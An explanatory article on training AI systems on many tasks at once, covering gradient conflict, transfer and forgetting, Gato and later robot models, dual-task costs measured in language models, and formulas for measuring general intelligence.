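For several tasks, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, divide the parameters into a set θ that every task shares and a smaller set φ for each task. The shared part might turn a photograph into a list of useful features, and each task's own part would turn those features into an answer. Training then minimises a weighted sum of the losses:

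L = w₁L₁(θ, φ₁) + w₂L₂(θ, φ₂) + … + wₖLₖ(θ, φₖ)

A larger weight w makes a task count more, though engineers typically set every weight to 1. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient for each task, adds up the weighted gradients and updates the shared parameters once.

Suppose a network has only two shared parameters, a and b, and is learning to translate and to drive. From its current settings, the translation loss falls fastest when (a, b) changes in the direction (2, 1), and the driving loss falls fastest in the direction (−1, 1). Raising b helps both tasks, but translation needs a higher a and driving needs a lower one. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1. A negative result means the directions are more than 90 degrees apart, in which case researchers say the gradients conflict.

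The table shows what different steps would do, with each direction multiplied by 0.01 to keep the step small.

| Training step | Change in (a, b) | Translation loss | Driving loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | (0.02, 0.01) | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Driving only | (−0.01, 0.01) | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Both, equal weights | (0.01, 0.02) | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Both, translation weighted 3 | (0.05, 0.04) | −0.14 | +0.01 |

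With equal weights, both tasks improve despite the conflict, though more slowly than each would alone. When translation is weighted three times as heavily as driving, it dominates the training step and driving gets worse.

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), Yu, Kumar and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients does no harm by itself. They expect harm when the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the losses curve sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less than expected from the gradients and hurts the other task more. When two gradients conflict, their method removes from each the part that opposes the other. If the gradients are g and h, g becomes g − (g·h / |h|²)h, and h changes in the same way. In the last row of the table, this would change the step to (0.039, 0.057). The translation loss would fall by 0.135, almost as much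 as before, and the driving loss would fall by 0.018 instead of rising. They report gains of more than 30 percentage points on some sets of reinforcement learning tasks.

Later comparisons were less favourable to such methods. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the losses worked at least as well, provided that training also included standard techniques to stop a network from fitting its training examples too closely. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for a weighted sum with well-chosen weights, although finding those weights took too much computing to be practical.

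### When one task helps another

Researchers judge joint training by how well the network does on examples it has not seen. They call the effect positive transfer if the network does better on a task than one trained on that task alone, and negative transfer if it does worse.

Mueller and colleagues produced both effects with small pictures of clothing. They split the pictures into two halves of 25,000 and trained a network to classify the first half. Adding the second half as another task improved the network's accuracy on new pictures, but adding it with shuffled labels reduced accuracy. Both effects appeared early in training.

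Across several sets of tasks, Mueller and colleagues found that the amount of conflict between the tasks' gradients had little or no correlation with accuracy on new examples, even though more conflict went with worse progress on the training examples. *CRLoMTL* (2026) still describes such conflict, measured as a negative product of gradients, as a common indicator of the harm. Harm can also occur with almost no conflict. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025), a network learned to predict the hardness of alloys from about 800 measurements while also learning their electrical resistivity. The two gradients were almost exactly at right angles on average. Yet as the resistivity data grew from 5,000 examples to 25,000, the share of the variation in hardness that the network could explain fell from 87% to 76%, apparently because the larger task dominated training.

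The form of the data also affects how well joint training works. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) compares agents trained on several environments together with agents trained on one each. Mixed training reduced performance by 1.3% when the environments were in text and by 10.7% when the same environments included images, although the underlying problems had not changed. So engineers can't yet tell from the descriptions of two tasks whether training on both will help, and usually have to train the network to find out.

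### Learning tasks one after another

Joint training needs the data for every task at the same time. If a network learns its tasks in sequence, it often loses the ability to do the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the invented example, a step on translation alone raises the driving loss by 0.01, and no later step corrects the increase because the driving examples are gone.

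Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used two methods to train it on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and programming, either mixed together or in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

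| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, mixed | 84.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| Supervised, in stages | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% |
| Reinforcement, mixed | 85.2% | 43.2% | 37.0% | 15.7% |
| Reinforcement, in stages | 86.6% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 17.3% |

Supervised training in stages left the model far worse at logic than before, even though logic was part of the training. Reinforcement learning in stages gave the best result in every column, although the differences in code are within the margin of error. Its gains also carried over better to other subjects. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%, while supervised training on mathematics alone lowered it to 28.0%.

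Zhu and colleagues explain the contrast by how much each method changes the weights. Supervised training, which has to pull the model towards someone else's answers, changed them more than 200 times as much as reinforcement learning did. The changes from reinforcement learning were small, and those for different subjects were almost at right angles to each other. The alloy experiment suggests that right angles aren't enough to protect a task, so the small size of the changes may matter more. Careful reasoning also helps in all four subjects, so the result may not hold for tasks as different as translating and driving.

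### Gato

DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, is the best-known attempt to train one network jointly on very different tasks. Unlike AlphaZero, it used the same weights for every task. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

Gato's central step was to turn every kind of data into a single sequence of tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. It represented each word or part of a word as a number from 0 to 31,999. Button presses were already whole numbers. Robot joint positions and forces can take any value, so Gato scaled each reading to between −1 and 1 and rounded it to one of 1,024 levels, numbered from 32,000 upwards. It cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network turned each square into an input of the same form as the others.

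Each moment in a game or robot task then became a stretch of the sequence, made up of an observation, a separator, and the action that followed. Gato learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, but training scored only its predictions of text and actions. To operate a robot arm, Gato received camera images and joint positions and predicted the tokens for the next movement, which software converted back into motion. Many tasks look alike at first, so the researchers began each test with part of a successful demonstration to show Gato which task to do.

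Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters, a size its developers chose so that it could control a real robot without delay. It trained on 604 tasks. For the simulated tasks, it imitated specialist programs trained by reinforcement learning, so each of those tasks needed a specialist before Gato could learn it. On a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the specialist's score, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks.

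That count overstates the variety, because 254 of the tasks came from a single collection of 3D mazes and similar scenes, and another 79 were Atari games. Half the specialist's score can also be a poor performance. Gato matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari did so at 44. Reed and colleagues think that a larger Gato would narrow the gap, and performance did improve steadily with size across the three versions they trained. But the comparison with the Atari-only network can't show how much of the gap came from interference between tasks and how much from Atari's smaller share of Gato's training.

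"A Generalist Agent" also reports a test of whether training on many tasks helped Gato learn new ones. The researchers withheld four tasks, trained a smaller version with 364 million parameters on the rest, and then trained it further on a limited number of demonstrations of each withheld task.

| Withheld task | Effect of earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Training on everything helped most; text and images alone gave no benefit |
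| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Training on everything helped most; text and images alone made it worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D scene | Other 3D scenes were enough; text and images alone also helped |
| Boxing on Atari | No benefit; a network with no earlier training seemed to do better |

Gato could transfer what it had learned to some new tasks but not others, and the training data that helped usually resembled the new task. The strongest result came from a real robot. Gato's training data included robots stacking red blocks on blue ones. After further training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took people under three hours to record, it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained on those demonstrations alone succeeded once in 200 attempts.

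Opinion on Gato was divided from the start. A ZDNet headline called it "mediocre" and asked why DeepMind had built it, while The Independent reported that DeepMind considered itself on the verge of human-level AI. The textbook *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that Gato did worse than specialist agents and needed further training for unfamiliar tasks, sometimes a lot for small gains, but that what it had already learned sometimes carried over to new tasks. MIT Technology Review valued Gato's ability to switch between skills without forgetting one to learn the next.

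Gato's results are much better evidence that one network can learn many skills than that having those skills makes it good at learning new ones. Defenders could fairly say that nobody had shown one set of weights doing such different things before, and that the scores were a starting point.

### Robots after Gato

DeepMind's next system of this kind controlled several types of robot arm but no longer held conversations or played video games. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a network of about the same size as its predecessor, trained on 240 object-handling tasks, with 13 more added by fine-tuning. To add a task, people steered a robot through it between 100 and 1,000 times. The researchers trained a copy of RoboCat on those demonstrations, let the copy practise and record more examples, and added the new data to the next round of general training. That round still included the old tasks, which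 protects against forgetting them.

Robot companies have since put more emphasis on broad initial training. In July 2026 or soon after, Clark's *Import AI 466* described ACT-2, a model for housework robots from the start-up Sunday. Sunday first trains a large model, then improves it with a small amount of data from its own robots. Sunday says the robots folded nine types of garment with a 99.1% success rate, including 778 successful folds, and that the improvements carried over to homes that were not in the model's training data. Sunday is also training the same base model to vacuum, fasten zips and make coffee.

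Testing whether the other tasks helped a robot learn to fold requires comparing it with a robot that has had the same folding practice but no training on the other tasks. Without that comparison, neither a count of 253 tasks nor a high folding score shows that they helped. The blue-on-green experiment came closest to this comparison and showed a large benefit, but the new task was almost the same as an old one.

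### Does learning from n tasks bring a √n gain?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) offer a mathematical reason to expect breadth to help in *On the Measure of a Model*. A generalisation bound limits how far a system's error on the examples it has seen can be from its true error. They claim that using n tasks instead of one tightens this bound by a factor of about √n, so 25 tasks would make it five times tighter.

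The proof by Dhar and colleagues assumes that the n tasks are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which gives a weight to every task of interest, and that each task has m examples. The error then has two sources. With too few examples, the results on each task are imprecise, which contributes about 1/√m. With too few tasks, the sample may not represent the distribution, which contributes about 1/√n. Leaving out constants and some slowly growing terms, the proof adds these to get 1/√m + 1/√n. Dhar and colleagues then state a bound of 1/√(nm), which is far smaller and does not follow from that sum. For 25 tasks with 100 examples each, the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, but the stated bound is 0.02.

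A simple example shows that the smaller figure can't be right in general. Suppose a system scores 90% on half of all tasks and 10% on the other half, so its true average is 50%. A tester picks 25 tasks at random and asks a million questions on each. The estimate will still typically miss by about 8 percentage points, because the 25 tasks may include too many of one kind, and only adding more tasks can fix this. The stated bound would put the error at around 0.02 points.

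A weaker version of the claim holds. The single-task bound that Dhar and colleagues give leaves out the error from sampling only one task, which is 1/√1, or 1. With that error included, the bound is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 for one task with 10,000 examples and 0.01 + 0.2 = 0.21 for 25 such tasks. This is a 4.8-fold improvement, close to the claimed fivefold. With only 100 examples per task, the improvement is 3.7-fold. So the gain approaches √n when each task has plenty of examples and the shortage of tasks is the main source of error.

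Real collections of tasks rarely meet the other condition. Gato's 254 related scenes were not independent draws from everything an agent might have to do, and developers tend to choose tasks for which they have data. The bound also concerns only how precisely a sample of tasks can be used to estimate a system's average performance, not whether that performance is good. Negative transfer could make a network worse at all 25 tasks while the estimate of its error became more precise. The argument therefore supports testing a system on many tasks more strongly than it supports training it on many.

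### Telling the model what to do

In the classic form of joint training, someone has to list the tasks in advance. Yu and colleagues give their network each example along with a code that works as a label, such as "task 3", so nobody can request a task that has no code. A language model takes a sentence instead of a code, and the sentence can describe a task that nobody listed.

One model can learn many tasks because its training text contains examples of them. Text from the web includes translations next to their originals, articles followed by summaries, and questions followed by answers. A model that predicts such text well has to be able to do a rough version of each task. In effect, it is trained jointly on an enormous mixture of tasks that nobody separated or labelled. Developers then usually train it further on many tasks written out as instructions. Dhar and colleagues mention T0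 and FLAN-T5 as models trained this way so that they would also follow instructions for tasks outside that training.

When a user describes a new task or gives a few examples of it in the prompt, the model's weights don't change. The model therefore keeps its other skills, but it loses what it learned from the prompt once that text leaves its context, unless the software running it saves notes. The necessary information must also fit in the prompt. Gato could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a single image could take up more than 100, so a prompt could hold only a few moments of any demonstration. Reed and colleagues found that prompting Gato with demonstrations of new tasks brought no significant improvement, and they had to retrain it for each one.

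Nobody can list everything in the training data of a modern language model. When developers say that a model can do a task it was not built for, they mean that they did not set out to teach it that task. The training data may still include a good deal of material about it.

### A robot dog, nine months apart

Anthropic ran the same experiment twice with models it had not designed for robotics. *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the August 2025 run, in which eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. One team of four could use Claude, while the other had only the internet and its own knowledge. The Claude team took about half as long. Claude Opus 4.1, the best Claude model at the time, could not do the work without people and got stuck connecting to the robot.

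The second run took place in May 2026, according to Anthropic co-founder Clark. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that this time Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone, using Claude Code as its harness, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to go on to the next task. The model's times are averages of three attempts.

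| | Four tasks that both teams finished | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes | Not finished |
| Team with Claude, 2025 | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

The tasks included connecting to the robot's camera and lidar and writing a program to detect the ball. Opus 4.7 needed about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. It failed at the final step, making the robot bring the ball back. It could position the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but could not correct the ball's path precisely enough. The teams' programs had also failed at this step, although people steering by hand managed it after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked.

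Ilie and colleagues write that the improvement came from general scaling, without a concerted effort on robotics. Outsiders can't check that, but it is plausible because the model's task was to write software for an unfamiliar machine whose maker had already solved walking and balance, and developers train their models heavily on programming. The experiment is good evidence that skill at programming extends to devices that a program can control. It did not test whether a language model can learn to move a body, as Gato and RoboCat learned to do.

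### Finishing Pokémon

General models have also begun to complete long video games. The forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Anthropic's Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. In January the blog's author gave an 80% chance that an AI would play such a game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, and in August judged that this had already happened.

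The forecast allowed no special training for the game, but it did allow a generic harness that gave no more help than the one used in Claude Plays Pokémon, Anthropic's earlier public attempt at the game. Any harness has to show the model the game and press the buttons it chooses. Some also keep notes, read the player's position from the game's memory or find a path across the map. The blog post doesn't list which of these extra features the two successful runs had, so it is hard to say how much of the achievement came from the model rather than the harness.

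The author thinks computation is the fairest basis for comparing the model with a child, and estimates that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and a leading model about 4 × 10¹¹ per token. Over 50 hours, the child's brain would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, enough for the model to process 450 million tokens. By that measure, the model may well have learned the game more efficiently. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the model.

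The model had also probably read about the game before playing it. *Pokémon Red* came out in the 1990s, and fans have since written detailed guides to every part of it. The blog's harder forecast, which was meant to exclude this advantage, required a model that had not trained on guides to the card game *Slay the Spire 2* to play as well as a top player with 50 hours of practice. It was still unmet in August. Even a project with a harness built for *Slay the Spire* won only 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher.

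## Carrying two tasks at the same moment

Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog and finished a Pokémon game in separate runs, with only one task in each. A driver following spoken directions, by contrast, has to steer and listen at the same time. Psychologists have long measured how much people's performance drops when they do two tasks at once, and researchers have recently begun similar experiments on language models.

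### Measuring the cost

*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) describes a well-known test of this kind, the operation span task. The participant checks a sum, such as "(2 × 5) + 3 = 14?", and then memorises a word. After two to six rounds, the participant has to recall all the words in order.

A dual-task experiment measures each task alone and then both together. It also needs a control condition, which adds material of similar length or effort but no real second task. Without this control, a lower score on the tasks together might only show that the participant had more to read.

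The formula for the dual-task cost is:

dual-task cost = (solo score − joint score) / solo score

Someone who recalls 60% of the words when that is their only task, and 40% while also doing sums, has lost 20 percentage points, or 33% of their single-task score. Someone who falls from 90% to 70% has also lost 20 points, but that is 22% of their single-task score. *Transfer Effects to a Multimodal Dual-Task after Working Memory Training*, a pilot study of older adults, uses the relative figure because it allows for differences in how well people do on a single task.

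Both tasks need a score, because people can keep doing one well by doing the other worse. According to *Age-Related Deficits of Dual-Task Walking*, a review of experiments in which people walk while doing something else, young people typically give priority to walking, but older people tend to favour the other task. Measuring only walking would therefore exaggerate the effect of age, and measuring only the other task would understate it. In *The performance of stroke survivors in turning-while-walking*, the experimenters told participants that both tasks were equally important.

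### Counting with a second task

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) ran a close equivalent on language models, with counting as the main task. The model receives a string such as "a, a, a, a" and must reply with the exact number of items. Each item adds to the total, which isn't written anywhere in the string. Writing "thirty so far" doesn't help much, because the items are identical and nothing marks where the thirtieth one was.

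Dai and Fan test each length in turn, starting from one item, and mark each answer right or wrong. They define a model's counting capacity as the length that best separates shorter lengths, where the model is right more than half the time, from longer ones, where it is right less than half the time. The first wrong answer would be a poor measure because it is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model answered correctly at some greater length after its first error. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

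They then put a second task in the prompt before the string and asked for two numbers, the answer to the second task followed by the count. In one version, the model followed a chain of pointers, each leading to the next. In another, it applied a rule to a row of digits, such as changing every 3 to a 7, and reported how many 7s the row then contained. A third version used a similar rule on a two-dimensional grid. Dai and Fan set the row and grid tasks at 60% of the size the model could manage when given only that task.

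The two controls were a grid of matched length with its answer printed in the prompt, and a passage with a multiple-choice question about a fact stated in it. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each took the whole counting test, or scan, five times in every condition.

| Second task | Gemini 3.7 Flash: mean capacity | Share of solo | Claude Sonnet 5: mean capacity | Share of solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
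| None | 357 | 1.00 | 95.0 | 1.00 |
| Control: grid with answer given | 324 | 0.91 | 88.2 | 0.93 |
| Control: reading question | 367 | 1.03 | 85.4 | 0.90 |
| Pointer chain | 332 | 0.93 | 63.4 | 0.67 |
| Row rule | 387 | 1.08 | 87.0 | 0.92 |
| Grid rule | 291 | 0.81 | 84.2 | 0.89 |

The effect was clearest for Sonnet 5 with the pointer chain, which lowered its capacity from 95.0 to 63.4, a drop of 33%. All five scans gave a capacity between 62 and 64, and the model followed the chain correctly every time. Some of the loss may come from the extra text, since the control grid also lowered capacity slightly. Compared with that control, the chain lowered capacity by 28%.

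The grid rule lowered Gemini's capacity by 19%, but this result is much less certain. Gemini's scans vary widely, and the control grid alone lowered its capacity to 324. If the rule and the control had the same effect, a gap at least this large between them would appear about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24).

With the grid rule, Sonnet 5 counted about as far as it did with the controls, but it got only 65% of the grids right, although they were well within the size it could manage when it did grids alone. The count alone would not have shown this problem with the grids.

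### Why one scan is not enough

When Dai and Fan first ran each condition once, the row rule seemed to cut Gemini's capacity by 36% and Sonnet's by 28%. Over five scans neither effect remained, and Gemini counted slightly further with the rule than without it.

The single scans were probably bad runs. Users can't turn off the randomness in either model's replies, and a scan of either one occasionally breaks down early. With the reading question, for example, Sonnet 5 reached 63 items in one scan and 89 to 92 in the other four. If a dual-task condition has only one scan and that scan breaks down early, the result looks the same as a drop caused by doing two tasks at once.

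Dai and Fan therefore say the evidence is limited to one second task in each model. They also don't claim that counting and the second task draw on a shared resource, because the tasks might interfere in some other way. They tested three second tasks on two models, which gave them six chances to find an effect. If the six tests were independent and there was no real effect, the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one apparent effect about 26% of the time. Gemini's grid result (p = 0.03 against solo counting) is weak by that standard, but Sonnet's pointer result (p = 0.001 against the control grid) is not.

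They also tried three models with downloadable weights, but these solved the row and grid tasks at most 7% of the time, so the models were hardly carrying a second task. The attempt showed why controls are necessary, because in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the controls alone cut counting capacity by almost half.

How much the two tasks overlap in time is also debatable, because a language model produces its output one token at a time and could finish the pointer chain before it starts to count. The experiment shows that a model can do worse when it has two tasks in one run, but it doesn't show that the loss comes from doing both at the same moment.

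### Interleaved sums and forgotten instructions

Emura and Sugawara mixed their two tasks more closely by placing the parts of sums between the words of a sentence, so that a model reads something like "The 4 chef + thanked 3 the = waiter". The model then answers a yes-or-no question about the sentence. In one condition the sentence has no sums, in another the model must ignore the sums, and in the dual task it must solve them. The condition with sums to ignore shows how much the added text alone hurts performance.

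Some of the sentences described absurd events, such as a cocktail blending a bartender. People under mental strain tend to misread such a sentence as the sensible version, in which the bartender blends the cocktail. GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini also shifted toward the sensible reading when they had to solve the sums, though o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy throughout. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally did about as badly when they could ignore the sums as when they had to solve them, so the mere presence of the sums could explain their lower accuracy.

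A small human comparison also shows the value of the control condition, in which people see sums but ignore them. Emura and Sugawara recruited 33 people and kept the data of the 14 who met their accuracy criteria. On absurd sentences, these people were right 92% of the time without sums, 84% with sums to ignore and 75% with sums to solve. Solving sums therefore lowered accuracy by a relative 18% compared with having no sums, but by only 11% compared with ignoring them. The group was too small for statistical tests. The researchers also discarded every trial with a wrong sum, so the results can't show whether people or models did worse at the arithmetic in order to understand the sentence.

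Users of language models often set a different pair of tasks by asking a question and specifying the form of the answer. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested three models on more than 8,000 prompts. Most of the prompts combined questions from standard tests with a formatting instruction that a program could check, such as writing only in capitals. The models followed the instruction 86% to 89% of the time when it came with a single writing request, and 67% to 72% of the time when Mittal added five arithmetic problems.

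Compliance fell most for instructions that apply at the end of an answer, such as closing with a set phrase, and hardly fell for bans on commas or particular words. According to Mittal, this is because a ban applies to every word the model writes, whereas a closing phrase becomes relevant only after hundreds of other words. Each type of instruction had only six test prompts, so the figures for individual types are rough.

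Putting the instruction under a prominent heading and repeating a reminder at the end raised compliance to at least 90%. But the prompts with reminders also left out the original writing request, which gave the models less to do. The reminder may therefore account for only part of the increase.

Mittal also measured the opposite effect. With a formatting instruction, o4-mini's accuracy on single arithmetic problems fell from 93.3% to 85.9%, a relative drop of 8%. Mittal's most striking figure is a relative drop of 71%, from 93% to 27%, but it compares single problems without the instruction to chains of three problems with it. Measuring the instruction's effect on chains would require testing the same chains without it.

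### Several problems in one prompt

A joint score can be lower than a solo score even when the tasks don't interfere. *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025) describes a test in which models saw two multiple-choice questions together and had to pick the correct combination of answers. Scores dropped sharply. But a model that gets 60% of single questions right should get only 36% of pairs right (0.6 × 0.6) if neither question affects the other. The formula would then give a dual-task cost of 40%.

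Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, avoid this problem by marking each answer separately. They chose questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when given one at a time, then put three to 20 of them in one prompt. With ten graduate-level science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5 scored about 7 percentage points lower.

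In the open-weight models, Li and colleagues could see how much reasoning each question received. With k questions in the prompt, each typically received about k^−0.54 times as much reasoning as it did alone, or about 29% as much when there were ten questions. The models could still answer easy questions, because they normally reason about them for longer than necessary, but they often failed questions that needed long reasoning. On two sets of questions that required little reasoning, accuracy did not fall. The models could still solve the harder problems but gave them too little computation, which better training might correct.

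Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models much longer lists of easy items, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. The success rate declined slightly up to about 100 items, then collapsed to below 20% at 2,000. The number of items had a stronger effect than the length of the text. But only an exactly correct total counted as a success. A model that classifies 99.9% of reviews correctly would classify 1,000 without a mistake only 37% of the time, so rare, independent errors could explain a good part of the collapse.

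*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports a similar decline in ten models as the number of instructions in a prompt grew, up to ten for writing and six for programming. The number of instructions alone predicted performance with an error of about 10%.

### Switching between tasks

An assistant that answers a maths question and then describes a photograph is doing one task at a time, though the maths exchange is still in its context when it turns to the photograph. Tests of this kind of switching therefore measure which tasks a system can do, and whether what remains from one task harms its performance on the next.

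Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, tested how switching tasks affects four models that accept both text and images. They gave each model a few completed examples of one task, then a question from another, and compared its score with its score when the examples and question came from the same task. Scores on image tasks were 16% to 40% lower after three text examples, while scores on text tasks were at most 6% lower after three image examples. The largest drop was 63%, when GPT-4.1-mini went from multiple-choice maths to questions about pictures.

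These figures probably overstate the harm from switching. Examples of the same task show a model what kind of answer to give, such as the very short answers that the picture questions require. A model given examples of a different task lacks that help and also has to switch. Comparing both scores with the score from a prompt with no examples would help to separate the two effects.

### When two copies will do

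Unlike a person, software can run as many copies at once. If Sonnet 5 counts less well while following a pointer chain, its operator can start two runs with the same weights and give each run one task, which removes the loss from doing both at once. The operator can divide Chen and colleagues' film reviews in the same way, giving each review a separate run and adding up the results with an ordinary program.

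Li and colleagues similarly recommend that AI agents hand steps that need a lot of reasoning to a subagent that starts with an empty context. Their data also shows one drawback of separating the work. Claude Opus 5 averaged 689 tokens per science question when it answered the questions separately and 564 when it answered six together, so separate runs needed 22% more output. Qwen3 14B, a smaller model, needed about three times as much.

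Some pairs of tasks are hard to split between copies of a system because each task changes what the other works with. Suppose one copy renames a function in a program while another writes new code that uses the old name. Each copy does its job correctly, but the program fails. The copies must either tell each other about every relevant change or take turns.

Real-time control leaves little time for such messages. A tester can't pause traffic while a model thinks, as they could with a video game. If a passenger says "not this turning, the next one", a separate copy can listen, but it has to pass on the instruction before the car reaches the junction.

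A single conversation is also difficult to divide between copies of a system. An insurance claims handler on the phone listens to the caller, checks the policy and decides what to ask next. A second copy could look up the policy, but the copy talking to the caller would still have to combine the policy with what the caller has just said to choose the best next question.

Splitting even separable tasks between two copies takes some coordination. If, hypothetically, a coordinator needs two minutes to brief the copies and three to combine their results, two ten-minute tasks take 15 minutes when split, compared with 20 one after the other, but the split uses 25 minutes of work in total. Two five-minute tasks take ten minutes either way, and anything shorter is slower when split. Tasks that affect each other also require messages along the way, and a copy may have to redo work that was based on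 outdated information. None of these experiments measured the time spent on coordination or rework, so it is unclear how often two copies would do better than one run that does both tasks somewhat less well.

### Concurrency and general ability

How much worse a system performs when it does two tasks at once is not evidence of how narrow or general it is. People can learn an enormous range of tasks and still do worse when two coincide, while two narrow programs on separate computers don't slow each other down.

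Counting capacity is also a poor guide to general ability. Dai and Fan found that it fell from 622 items in Claude Opus 4.6 to 133 in Opus 4.8, while scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract grid puzzles, rose over the same releases.

Counting may be more informative about long jobs, in which a system has to keep track of a situation over many steps. Dai and Fan compared the counting capacity of 24 models with their time horizons, which the research organisation METR measures by how long people need for the tasks a model can complete. Models that could count further tended to have longer horizons, even after allowing for general capability (a partial correlation of 0.74). They found this link by searching through 66 benchmarks and say that it needs testing on more models. They have not shown that a model must count well to do long jobs, or that counting well is enough.

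## Putting breadth into numbers

Counting capacity and dual-task cost each describe how a system copes with one particular demand. To compare systems by how many kinds of task they can do, researchers have to combine many scores into one number, usually an average. Dhar and colleagues define generality as a system's average score over a task distribution, meaning the set of tasks of interest with a weight for each:

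generality = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the score on one task, and the weights w add up to 1. A weight might reflect how often people need the task or how much they would pay for it.

The result depends heavily on how the tester lists the tasks. In this invented example, the last column counts translation between nine pairs of languages as nine separate tasks. Each system's score is the same for all nine.

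| | Translation | Driving | Average, two tasks | Average, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System P | 90 | 30 | 60 | 84 |
| System Q | 50 | 80 | 65 | 53 |

System Q leads on the first list and P on the second, although neither system has changed. Splitting one task into nine gives it nine times the weight.

Published indexes change in the same way. When the company Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in its Intelligence Index with new ones, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder, even though the models had not become worse. Dhar and colleagues consider it an advantage that testers can add tasks as people find new uses for AI, but averages from different years may not be comparable as a result.

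### Averaging over every possible task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing a list by including every task that a computer could present. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- π is the agent, the system whose intelligence the formula measures.
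- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and responds to its actions. Chess is one example, with a reward for winning.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
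- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted sum of its expected rewards.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of program. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally because there are infinitely many of them. They favoured simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should first try the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58, which a marker would count as wrong.

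Deep Blue would have very low universal intelligence. It would get a high reward in chess, but chess is just one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly in almost all the others. Legg and Hutter calculate that it would score below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one.

As with Chollet's definition, nobody can compute the formula exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program. A program shorter than the best one known may run forever, and no general method can determine whether it will stop. Legg and Hutter accept this and present their formula as a definition of intelligence, leaving practical tests for later.

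Legg and Veness built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, used each program as an environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent collected. Each extra bit in a program's length halves the chance of generating it, so they did not need to calculate the weights. They discarded programs that ran for too long.

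The choice of programming language raises the problem of weights again. Legg and Veness point out that a language designed for handling lists would give more weight to environments with list-like structure, while one designed for logic would favour logical rules. In theory, switching languages changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight a millionfold. Legg and Veness expected the choice to matter for the learning programs of their time, though perhaps not enough to make the test useless.

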